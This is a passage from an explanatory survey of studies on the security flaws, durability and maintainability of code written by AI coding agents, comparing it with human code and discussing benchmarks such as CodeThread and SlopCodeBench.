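| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |

About 9.1% of commits introduced at least one issue, ranging from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Those commits introduced an average of 17.5 issues each. Only 1.7% of commits introduced a security issue. Claude's commits averaged 0.103 security issues each and Copilot's 0.045, but longer commits have more room for issues. The researchers also warn that developers may use the tools for different kinds of work.

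Two rules accounted for 59% of the security issues. One matches code that builds a file path from separate pieces, which can let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The other matches unsafe format strings, which are templates for inserting values into text. Both patterns are usually harmless if nobody outside the program can control the input. Among the more worrying cases, Copilot wrote code in Microsoft's data-formulator project that inserted a user-supplied table name directly into a database query, which could let an attacker run their own database commands. The code stayed in the repository for several weeks.

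AI-written commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The comparison somewhat favors AI, because a new issue counted only if it was on a changed line, while an old one counted as fixed wherever it had been.

*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that received no comments and found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. A pull request that removes one vulnerability and adds another would count as no net change. Still, both studies suggest that only one or two changes in a hundred affect what a security scanner finds.

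### How long the issues last

Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version:

| Time since the issue was introduced | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The oldest group doesn't have the fewest issues left, as it would if developers steadily repaired old ones, so most disappearances probably happen early. But the groups come from different commits, and a few very large commits could shift any of these percentages.

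Some of the other 77.3% of issues may have disappeared without being repaired. An issue counts as gone even if someone deletes or rewrites its file for an unrelated reason. Liu and colleagues also searched for commits on every branch, so some issues may have been in work that nobody merged. In Xia and Miller's data, about three-quarters of agent lines were still unmodified when the study ended. The datasets differ, but it would be surprising if developers left most lines alone yet repaired most of the issues in them.

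The overall survival rate of 22.7% may also understate how often issues from a typical commit survive. When the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, their accuracy figures implied that 48 had actually survived, about twice the overall rate. They drew these issues from a sample of commits, which may have given less weight to commits with hundreds of issues than the overall rate does.

The tracked issues are mostly recent, which is a bigger limit on any claim about long-run health. Just over half were less than three months old, and under 5% were more than nine months old. The survival rates are also broken down by age and not by type, so it's unclear whether security issues last longer than unused variables.

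Liu and colleagues chose not to include a human comparison group because unlabelled AI code would have contaminated it. This was reasonable, but it means their data can't show whether 9.1% is high. Earlier research they cite found that people also introduce code smells during normal development and leave them in place for a long time. The study establishes that AI-written changes leave problems behind, but not that they leave more than human changes would.

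The same limit applies to *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025). In February 2024, Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub for files with comments crediting an AI tool and collected 7,703 in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, more than nine-tenths of them crediting ChatGPT. They ran CodeQL, GitHub's static-analysis tool, and kept warnings that matched an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types. After they excluded files where the AI tool's name appeared outside a comment, 861 of the remaining 7,117 (12.1%) had at least one such weakness. The rate was 16% to 19% for Python and about 9% for JavaScript.

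Some of those weaknesses may be in human-written code, because Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment crediting the AI tool as AI-written, and the first weakness was typically 43 lines below it. Their ranking of the tools is also doubtful. They report one weakness per 1,739 lines of Copilot's Python code and one per 399 lines of ChatGPT's, but dividing their own totals gives one per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT, which reverses the order. The models that produced these files are now several generations old, so the 12.1% is mainly of historical interest.

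### Comparisons with human code

Xia and Miller compared agent commits with human commits in the same 182 projects they used to study repairs. They ran the security scanner Semgrep, which Liu and colleagues also used, before and after each commit. They also ran OSV-Scanner, which checks the versions of a project's outside libraries against a list of known vulnerabilities. They then compared new findings per changed line, using a model that adjusts for differences between repositories.

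| New findings per changed line | Agent rate ÷ human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Security findings in source code | 1.14 | 1.08 to 1.21 |
| Severe findings in source code | 1.51 | 1.33 to 1.70 |
| Vulnerable dependencies | 1.10 | 1.06 to 1.15 |
| Severe vulnerabilities in dependencies | 1.15 | 1.08 to 1.23 |

Most of the extra findings that agents introduce in source code seem to be severe. If human commits introduce 10 findings in some number of lines, 2 of them severe, agents would introduce 11.4 in the same number of lines, about 3 of them severe. The less serious findings would rise only from 8 to about 8.4. The gap between agents and humans is smaller for dependencies. One plausible cause of that gap is that models recommend library versions that were common in their training data, before anyone had discovered the flaws in them.

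As with complexity, a rate per line understates the difference if agents write more lines for the same feature. Agent-written lines later received security fixes at a somewhat higher rate, but this could be due to chance, so it does not yet confirm the gap. Security fixes are rare, and a year may be too short for many of the flaws to be found.

Mao and colleagues' results were more favourable to AI. They matched each function or file credited to AI with up to two older, human-written ones of similar size from the same repository. CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were nearly equal, at 0.514 for AI-written code and 0.520 for human code.

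Much of the difference in total alerts has little to do with security. The two most common weakness types were values that a program stores but never uses and code that can never run. They made up 44.6% of the alerts for AI-written code and 51.0% for human code. If those shares apply to all alerts, these two types account for about 70% of the difference in the totals. AI-written code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python.

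The two studies therefore disagree mainly about severe problems, where Xia and Miller found an excess of about 50% and Mao and colleagues found none. They used scanners with different rules for what is severe, and they studied different kinds of AI use. A developer who asks ChatGPT for one function and credits it in a comment has probably checked the code more closely than someone who merges a large agent commit. Xia and Miller's result is more relevant to coding agents, although it comes from only 182 projects.

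Mao and colleagues also compared 77 measures of the code itself, including length, nesting and cyclomatic complexity. Many differences were statistically significant, but most were too small to matter in practice. AI-written files had more comments and, unexpectedly, less duplication, with 14.3% duplicated lines against 27.6% for human files. The sample had two human files for each AI file, which could create extra matches between files, but AI files still had less duplication when the researchers kept only one human file for each. This is further evidence against the claim that AI-written code is generally more repetitive, at least for code that developers chose to label.

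Differences were limited in the first seven days, but by 30 and 90 days AI-written code had received more edits from more people, and slightly more fixes. It also took longer to stabilise. Commits with repeated follow-up work accounted for much of the difference.

The choice of human controls could explain part of the extra activity. Mao and colleagues took them from stable periods, when a project was mature and its size varied by no more than 20%, but didn't restrict the AI-written code to such periods. A function added during a burst of development will probably receive more edits than one added during a quiet period, whoever wrote it. The delayed gap is still a good reason not to judge code after a week, but it doesn't isolate how much maintenance AI adds.

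### From a warning to an exploitable flaw

A scanner warning means that code matches a risky pattern. An attacker can exploit the code only if untrusted input reaches it, no other check blocks that input, and the result does harm. In the hysteria2 project, Copilot wrote a call that passes a command to the operating system's shell. Semgrep flags this pattern because a shell can run extra commands hidden in its input. But this command was fixed text, so an attacker could not insert anything. Liu and colleagues call this security debt because the call would become dangerous if a later change put user input into the command.

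The manual check confirmed that the code had the reported problem for 85.9% of warnings, but that doesn't mean 85.9% of the security warnings were exploitable. Scanners also miss many serious mistakes, such as a page that shows one customer another customer's invoices.

Running an attack gives firmer evidence. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used working exploits to test whether agents copy flaws from the code around them. In one experiment, agents added a new web service to a repository that already contained others. The 96 tasks combined 24 kinds of service with four programming frameworks. The researchers kept each task the same and changed only whether the existing services were secure, then attacked the new service, for example by sending database commands disguised as ordinary input.

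The other experiment used 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed code that had once contained a memory-safety flaw and asked an agent to write the missing part. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included or lacked the necessary protection, such as a check that data fits in the space reserved for it. The researchers then ran an exploit for the original flaw to test whether the agent had recreated it.

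Every agent wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. In the web tasks, insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of services that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with no neighbouring code. In the C and C++ tasks, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower with insecure examples than with secure ones. The weakness is not limited to old models, since the agents included ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

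The C and C++ estimate comes from only 20 pairs, chosen because they had very similar code elsewhere, so the effect on an average task is probably smaller. Code that passes the tests may still be unsafe, since the exploits cover only certain flaws. The study also has no human comparison group. People copy nearby code too, and may copy its flaws as often as AI does.

When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked to explain their choice, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits the result of the controlled comparison. Telling agents to be careful about existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it.

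If agents copy patterns from existing code, one unrepaired flaw can lead to several more, and the harm from leaving it grows as agents add code. Scans don't account for this because they count each warning once, as if its harm stayed in one place.

### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI-written commits

Researchers can also look beyond scanner warnings by starting from flaws that people have reported and fixed, many of which have a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. They find the commit that fixed the flaw, use Git to see which earlier commit last changed the repaired lines, and check whether an AI wrote that commit.

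The middle step often fails. If the flaw is a missing permission check, for example, the fix may only add a line. There is then no faulty line to trace, and the search may lead to a harmless line nearby. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) cites research in which standard tracing tools struggled to find the commits that introduced vulnerabilities. Tracing with an AI agent reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

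Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* applies this method to public security advisories. It looks for the signatures of 40 AI tools in the commits it traces, then uses a language model to judge whether each matching commit introduced the flaw. Between May 2025 and March 24, 2026, it linked 78 CVEs to AI-written code, 43 of them rated high or critical.

These 78 came from 46,831 advisories, of which only 24%, or roughly 11,200, had the known fix needed to trace a vulnerability to its source. The 78 are about 0.2% of all the advisories and 0.7% of those with a fix, and both shares miss AI code without a signature. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, told The Register, in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, that the count is a lower bound and not a ratio. He gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 advisories. Its developers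 appear to have relied heavily on AI, but most of the traces are gone, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

Those 20 cases were also more than a quarter of the 74 that the radar had found by then, which makes its trend hard to interpret. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. AI-written code was growing, but not sixfold in two months. More of the rise probably came from people searching a few popular projects closely, or from more tools signing their commits.

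One entry is a flaw that Devin introduced in pdfme, the project where a single large pull request made Devin's code look durable in the survival studies. The flaw lets a small compressed file expand until it uses up the computer's memory. It is unclear whether that pull request introduced the flaw, but code in regular use can contain a flaw like this and still go unmodified for months.

Wang and colleagues tried to avoid relying on signatures by applying their classifier to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. They attributed over 75% of the vulnerabilities to people and the rest to AI. However, the classifier's false-positive rate of about 29% could produce an AI share this large even if people had written all the vulnerable code.

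The paper's other results are no more reliable. One section reports that AI introduces a larger share of vulnerabilities than it fixes in every language, but another reports that its share of fixes is consistently higher through 2022 and most of 2023. The paper found no significant difference in severity, with a median score of 7.0 out of 10 for AI and 7.1 for people. Attackers could reach 86.8% of the AI-labelled flaws over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human ones. This gap could reflect programming language, since the classifier labels far more C# and TypeScript files as AI-written than C files, and developers use C# and TypeScript heavily for web software.

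Agents also write some security fixes, which a count of introduced flaws leaves out. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) searches reviewed GitHub advisories for fixes with visible signs of agent use. It treats these only as possible agent-written fixes, because the signs don't prove who wrote the code.

### Why vulnerability totals mislead

The total number of published vulnerabilities has risen quickly as AI-written code has spread. More than 100,000 were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for the whole of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). It would be easy to blame AI-written code, but the security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI tools that find flaws. The total depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws exist:

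recorded vulnerabilities = existing flaws × share that someone finds and reports

The number of reported flaws can rise even as software becomes safer. Suppose a set of programs contains 1,000 flaws and researchers report 5% of them in a year, or 50. The next year the programs contain only 900 flaws, but better tools let researchers report 12% of them, or 108. Many reported flaws may also date from long before anyone used AI to write code.

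Some recorded vulnerabilities don't exist. The security company JFrog examined 55 from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*. They still reached the US government's official database, and one received the maximum severity score of 10.

Uneven detection also distorts comparisons between AI-written and human code, and can do so in either direction. Human code has usually been in use for longer. If people discover 10% of the remaining flaws each year, they will have found about 41% of the flaws in five-year-old code but only 5% of those in six-month-old code. If both had the same number of flaws per line to begin with, the older code would have about eight times as many published vulnerabilities per line. Heavy scrutiny of a new AI-built project such as OpenClaw has the opposite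 effect and makes AI-written code look worse. A fair comparison would need AI-written and human code of the same age, in similar projects, with the same people or tools searching both for flaws they can confirm by exploiting them.

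## Experiments on changing AI-written code later

Scanners and repair records show faults that code already has, but not how hard the code will be to change. The most direct way to measure that is to have people or agents make the same follow-on change to two versions of a program that do the same job, one with AI-written code and one with human-written code. The version that takes less time to change, or that fewer people or agents fail to change, is more maintainable.

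Setting the same task on both versions of the code removes the differences between tasks that complicate repository studies. It also requires someone to work with code that developers might otherwise avoid. Professional developers rarely have days to spare for an experiment, so researchers have either given people small tasks or used agents in their place.

### Developers extending other people's code

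*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-phase experiment run in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a recipe-finding Java web application of about 2,500 lines. Those using an AI assistant produced 39 working solutions, and those without one produced 37. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each of 75 new participants one of these solutions to extend without AI.

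AI users' median time to finish the first phase was 30.7% shorter than the other group's. The model's estimated speedup for habitual AI users was 55.9%. The researchers let people work as they preferred instead of assigning AI at random, so neither figure isolates the effect of AI.

The second phase was randomised, and it found no significant difference on any of its four measures:

| Second-phase result | Extending AI-assisted code | Extending unassisted code |
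|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

CodeHealth is a score based on code smells, sold by the company CodeScene, where Borg works.

The 37-minute difference in completion time favours AI-assisted code, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The experiment therefore can't rule out that AI-assisted code takes about a fifth longer to extend. The researchers planned for 128 people in the second phase but got 75. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

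Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If bad code had made people give up, the completion times would not show it. But the researchers invited about three people for each first-phase solution, which implies that roughly a third finished in both groups, so uneven dropout probably doesn't obscure a large effect.

The submitted code shows one weak sign of a problem with AI-assisted code. Of the people extending AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complex function worse, usually by adding another branch to the search function, compared with 31% of those extending unassisted code. However, the people extending AI-assisted code were also more likely to remove such a problem (20% against 9%), and the two groups' overall CodeHealth scores were almost equal.

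The experiment did not test most of the ways developers use AI today. Participants mainly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and nobody gave the whole task to an agent. The follow-on task was small, with a median of 57 added lines in one group and 80 in the other, and some participants called it simplistic. The 2,500-line application is also too small for some kinds of technical debt to matter. A developer can read all of it in an afternoon and find any existing function that does what they need, which isn't possible in a codebase a hundred times larger.

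### Agents extending agent code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used agents for the follow-on work, which allowed thousands of trials on real projects. Its framework, CodeThread, starts from existing benchmark tasks. Each task includes a past version of a project, a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add, and tests that check the result.

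CodeThread first deletes the bodies of the functions involved, leaving only their names and inputs. A language model describes what the missing code should do, and an agent rewrites it from that description. The rewritten version has to pass every test the original passed and fail the tests for the follow-on task, since otherwise the agent would already have done the later work. The human version is the code the project's developers originally wrote.

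The same model then attempts the benchmark's original task on both versions. It succeeds if the new tests pass and the old ones still do. Because the task and the model stay the same, the difference in success rates should come from who wrote the deleted functions.

The researchers tested four models on 1,377 tasks from 78 repositories in ten programming languages. They excluded many tasks because an agent's rewrite failed the checks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of bug fixes in Python projects, between 186 and 233 of 441 tasks remained for each model. The main comparison uses the 406 tasks from the full set that remained for all four models. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when an agent built on agent code instead of human code. The bottom row and most of the task counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

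| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All tasks | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

Agents succeeded less often on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Across all models, they succeeded in 832 of 1,624 attempts on human-written code and 743 of 1,624 on agent-written code, a drop of 5.5 points. GPT-5 solved 187 tasks on each version, so it had no net loss. The large swings on FeatBench mean little, because one task there changes the success rate by 6.2 points.

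Refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing what it does, had the largest average drop, at 8.2 points. The drop was 6.3 points for new features and 4.1 for bug fixes. Bug fixes tend to involve fewer files, so the agent may have had less need to build on the rewritten functions.

Each model attempted each version only once, and an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next even when the code is identical. In the full data, which include tasks that not every model shared, 454 pairs of attempts had one success and one failure. The agent succeeded only on human code in 292 of these pairs (64.3%) and only on agent code in 162 (35.7%). Chance alone should produce about equal numbers of each, so a split this uneven is very unlikely to be chance. But if chance produced all 162 results favouring agent code, it probably also produced about 162 of the 292 favouring human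 code. That would leave roughly 130 failures on agent code that chance doesn't explain, or about 5% of some 2,500 pairs.

### What predicts the failures

Patel and colleagues then looked for features that distinguish pairs where only the human code led to success from pairs where only the agent code did. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means the feature made a result in favour of human code more likely.

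| Feature of the agent version, compared with the human version | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cyclomatic complexity in the rewritten functions | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Higher cognitive complexity in the rewritten functions | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| More executable statements in the rewritten functions | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Changed input validation or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
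| More executable statements after the follow-on task | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |

The complexity and size of the rewritten functions did not predict which version would fail. This is a reason not to judge agent code by those measures alone, but it doesn't show that complexity is harmless. The confidence intervals are wide, partly because complexity and size tend to rise together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The measures also cover only the few functions that the agent rewrote, so the result doesn't apply to complexity that builds up across a repository.

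In the follow-on task, however, an agent that ended up with more code on the agent version was more likely to fail on that version. The extra code may have caused the failure, or the agent may have written more because it was already struggling.

The clearest warning sign in the rewritten code itself was a change in how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. In the human version of one TypeScript web interface, clicking an option opened a dialog box. The agent's rewrite added a property that could disable the option, and the dialog no longer opened, but the existing tests still passed. In the follow-on task, the agent added a new option with the same property, and all nine new tests failed because the dialog never appeared. The agent treated a flaw in the existing code as a pattern to follow, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments on insecure code.

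A language model identified these changes by comparing the two versions. A person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 48 on whether validation or error handling had changed, although they saw the model's reasoning first. A second model's labels gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

These changes explain only some of the failures. The researchers examined 262 cases where the agent version failed, the human version succeeded, and the rewritten code differed by more than style. The difference survived the follow-on task unchanged in 85.9% of these cases, but the model could trace the failing test to it in only 20.6%. Most of the rest failed for reasons the researchers have not identified, and some probably failed by chance.

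The traced failures occurred because the agent's code behaved slightly differently from the original, and no existing test covered the difference. The code wasn't necessarily tangled or hard to read, so these failures don't fit the usual picture of technical debt. CodeThread therefore measures hidden errors as well as how hard the code is to change.

The design also gives human code some advantages. The project's developers wrote the follow-on tests for a program that behaved like the original. If the description given to the agent left out an unusual rule, the agent could break that rule without making an obvious mistake. The human version may also have been in the models' training data. The human code had already been used in its project, while nobody reviewed the agent's rewrite. The 5.5-point drop is good evidence that replacing established code with unreviewed agent code makes later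 work less reliable, but weaker evidence that agents write less maintainable code when they build something new.

### What poor structure costs an agent

CodeThread varies who wrote the code, while two other experiments vary how clean the code is. Cleanliness is closer to what measures of complexity and duplication are meant to capture.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six pairs of repositories that behave the same but differ in their number of static-analysis warnings. Agents created three of the pairs by making a clean repository messier, for example by copying logic and adding dead code, and the other three by cleaning up a messy one. The researchers then ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 33 tasks, ten times per task on each version, for a total of 660 trials. The task descriptions named no files, so the agent had to find the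 relevant code itself.

The agent succeeded about equally often on clean and messy code. On clean code, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. It also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited, which the researchers interpret as less uncertainty about its earlier edits.

Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the tool that defined "clean" in the study, although the unchanged success rate does not favor its product. They did not check whether the agent broke the repositories' existing tests, so messy code could have caused damage that the success rate did not measure. In the three repositories that agents cleaned up, cognitive complexity per line was only 5% to 9% lower than in the messy versions, so those pairs are a weak test of whether complexity matters.

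A smaller experiment at the consultancy Thoughtworks showed a much larger saving. *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026) describes an application of about 150,000 lines that a developer built entirely with agents, mostly without reading the code. All the code for reading and writing stored data had ended up in one file of 17,155 lines. The developer had an agent reorganise the file in stages. After each stage, a fresh agent made the same small change, and the developer recorded the agent's token use and then discarded the change. Each agent had no memory of earlier attempts, so practice could not reduce token use in later ones.

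| Stage | Lines in this part of the program | Largest file | Input tokens for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refactoring | 17,155 | 17,155 | 159,564 |
| After removing repeated code | 16,469 | 16,469 | 171,251 |
| Before the final split | 16,553 | 7,225 | 107,205 |
| After the final split | 16,608 | 3,695 | 27,360 |

Input tokens fell by 83%, although the amount of code hardly changed. Removing repeated code did not reduce token use by itself. Token use fell once the agent could open a small relevant file instead of a huge one, though the developer argues that the earlier stages made it possible to split the code sensibly.

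Repeating an identical change with fresh agents is a sound design, but the experiment covered only one change to one part of one program, with a single run at each stage. The developer estimated tokens from how much text the agents reported reading. The experiment did not measure whether the changes worked, and it had no human-written code for comparison. It shows that an extreme structural problem can make agents use more tokens, but the 7% to 8% found by Trivedi and Schmitt is a better guide to the typical effect.

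The saving in money was also small, at about 40 cents per change. The developer estimates that the refactoring used at most five million tokens. At 132,204 tokens saved per change, it would take up to 38 similar changes to save as many tokens as the refactoring used. How long that takes depends on how often agents edit the file.

### Whether better agents will make poor structure harmless

All these results come from particular models, and models are improving quickly. If future agents can easily change code that today's agents can't, teams could reasonably leave messy code for those agents to fix or even replace entirely. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that AI has changed the economics of rewriting software from scratch, which was long considered a serious mistake. Its examples include GitHub, which moved the program that runs its Copilot agent to a new language,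 producing about 800,000 lines of code.

The experiments give this argument some support. Messy code did not lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate, GPT-5 had no net loss on agent code, and complexity did not predict CodeThread's failures. An agent can read a long, repetitive file without getting tired. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* argues that maintainable code still reduces how much an agent must read and a person must review for each change. That is true, but the reading cost matters less as tokens get cheaper.

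The argument is much weaker for code that does the wrong thing. A better agent may untangle a complicated function, but it can't tell from the code alone whether someone disabled an option on purpose. It needs a test, a written requirement or a person who remembers. Without one of these, the agent may preserve the mistake or remove something users rely on.

Rewriting doesn't avoid this problem. CodeThread's first step is a small test of rewriting, in which agents received a description of each missing function and wrote versions that passed all the existing tests. Even so, 2,153 of the 2,517 versions differed from the original by more than style. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different method that gives the same result, but others broke later work. A team that plans to regenerate its code therefore needs a much more complete record of what the program should do than most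 projects have. Verraes (2026), in *Software Design in the Agentic Age*, suggests that specifications could eventually replace code as the main record of a system. This would make rewriting safer only if people kept the specifications complete and correct.

Better models may also write fewer hidden errors. CodeThread can't separate this from being better at coping with them, because each model built only on its own code. GPT-5 may have had no net loss because its rewrites were closer to the originals or because it worked around the rewrites' flaws. Researchers could test this by having every model extend every other model's code, then repeating the experiment with newer models on the same old code. If the gap between human and agent code disappeared, that would be good evidence that later agents can cope with earlier agents' errors.

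Even then, a team would have to deal with bugs and slow changes until those agents arrived, and would then depend on them. Verraes thinks that code quality probably still matters but that agents can increasingly take care of it, and he recommends keeping systems in a state that human engineers could take over again. In the Thoughtworks experiment, the agent still had limited ability to clean up its own code. It skipped the most valuable stage of the refactoring on its first pass, and the developer had to tell it to go back.

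## What happens when agents keep extending their own code

CodeThread measured one follow-on task at a time, in programs that people had designed. When an agent builds a whole program and then extends it repeatedly, a poor early design can make every later change harder. Researchers study this with iterative benchmarks, which give an agent a series of requirements and have it extend its own code to meet each one. The most detailed is SlopCodeBench, named after "slop", slang for low-quality code that models produce in bulk.

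### How SlopCodeBench works

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a new specification and the code it wrote before, but not its earlier conversation, so it must work out its earlier design by reading the code.

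The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. They don't name any functions or files, because that would give away part of the design. Tests then check the output. The agent sees a few examples in the specification but never the tests or their results.

One of the problems asks for a tool that searches source code:

| Checkpoint | New requirement | What it demands of the design |
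|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find exact text and text patterns in Python files | Almost any design works |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ as well | Logic written only for Python has to change |
| 3 | Match code by its structure, with placeholders | Text search is no longer enough |
| 4 | Select parts of the code by rule and fix matches automatically | The tool must edit files and handle conflicting edits |
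| 5 | Search Go, Rust and Java as well | Every part that treats languages separately has to change again |

A pattern with a placeholder, such as "print($X)", finds every call to "print", whatever is inside the brackets. An agent that spreads Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. If the agent instead puts each language behind a common interface, it can add more languages with few other changes.

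The benchmark scores correctness in three ways. A strict pass requires the code to pass every test for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones. An isolated pass requires only the current checkpoint's tests, and a core pass requires only the tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows directly. The best of the 15 models in the paper, GPT-5.5, had a strict pass at 14.8% of checkpoints (29 of 196), an isolated pass at 28.1% and a core pass at 66.8%. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. (The paper's text credits Claude Opus 4.5 with the highest core rate, but its table gives that model 57.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 67.3%.)

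The strict score makes agents look less capable than they are. An agent that makes one small mistake at the first checkpoint and never fixes it fails every later checkpoint too, even if it does everything else correctly. The agent is also never told when a test fails.

### How it measures erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues noticed that agents tend to add new logic to a function that is already complicated instead of writing a separate one. Their first measure, structural erosion, tracks how much of a program's complexity ends up in such functions. It starts by giving each function a mass:

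mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

structural erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

The square root reduces the influence of length, so a function with four times as many lines has only twice the mass. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 24 and 100 lines, and five with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 24 × 10 = 240. Each small one has a mass of 4 × 4 = 16, so the five together have a mass of 80. Only the large function is above the threshold, so erosion is 240 ÷ 320, or 0.75.

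Suppose the agent needs to add six more decisions. If it puts them in the large function, that function grows to a complexity of 30 and 121 lines, its mass rises to 330, and erosion rises to 330 ÷ 410, or 0.80. If it writes a new function with a complexity of 7 and 25 lines, the new function's mass is 35 and erosion falls to 240 ÷ 355, or 0.68.

The second measure is verbosity:

verbosity = lines flagged as wasteful or duplicated ÷ all lines

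Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are flagged as wasteful, duplicated, or both. If a 200-line program has 50 flagged lines and 30 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are in both groups, its verbosity is 70 ÷ 200, or 0.35. The researchers wrote 137 rules to flag patterns such as a variable that is used only once. They based these rules partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the rules are probably better at finding agents' bad habits than people's.

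### How the code changed over repeated extensions

Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoint in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Some growth is natural as a program gains features, but the average complexity of the most complex function also rose, from 27.5 to 69.0.

Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called "forge" shows how this happens. Its main function began with 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used a standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches, one for "--role admin" and one for "--role=admin". The agent never wrote a shared function to handle both forms, and the main function reached 240 lines and a complexity of 92.

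Duplication accounted for most of the increase in verbosity. The share of duplicated code grew by 96%, while the density of lines that broke a rule grew by only 0.3%.

The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold from the start of a problem to the end, and the core pass rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Decaying code may have contributed, but later checkpoints may also be harder, and a larger program takes more reading even if it is well designed. The benchmark can't separate these causes because no agent attempted the later checkpoints from a clean version of the same program.

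The paper's own check suggests that erosion explains little of either trend. Erosion had a correlation of −0.018 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint and 0.167 with that checkpoint's cost. The number of lines in the program predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Across the other thresholds and ways of counting size that the researchers tried, the strongest correlation between erosion and the pass rate was only −0.136. These correlations pool many problems and agents, which could hide a stronger effect within a single problem, but they give no reason to treat rising erosion as a predictor of failures.

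### Comparison with human repositories

To judge whether these scores are unusual, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each. In the table, a step is one checkpoint for agents and the gap between two sampled commits for people.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
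| Change in erosion per step | +0.026 | +0.005 |
| Change in verbosity per step | +0.014 | +0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Agent code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as code in the GitHub projects it was compared with. Projects with under 100 stars scored about the same as those with over 10,000, so the gap isn't just a result of comparing agents with famous, well-kept projects.

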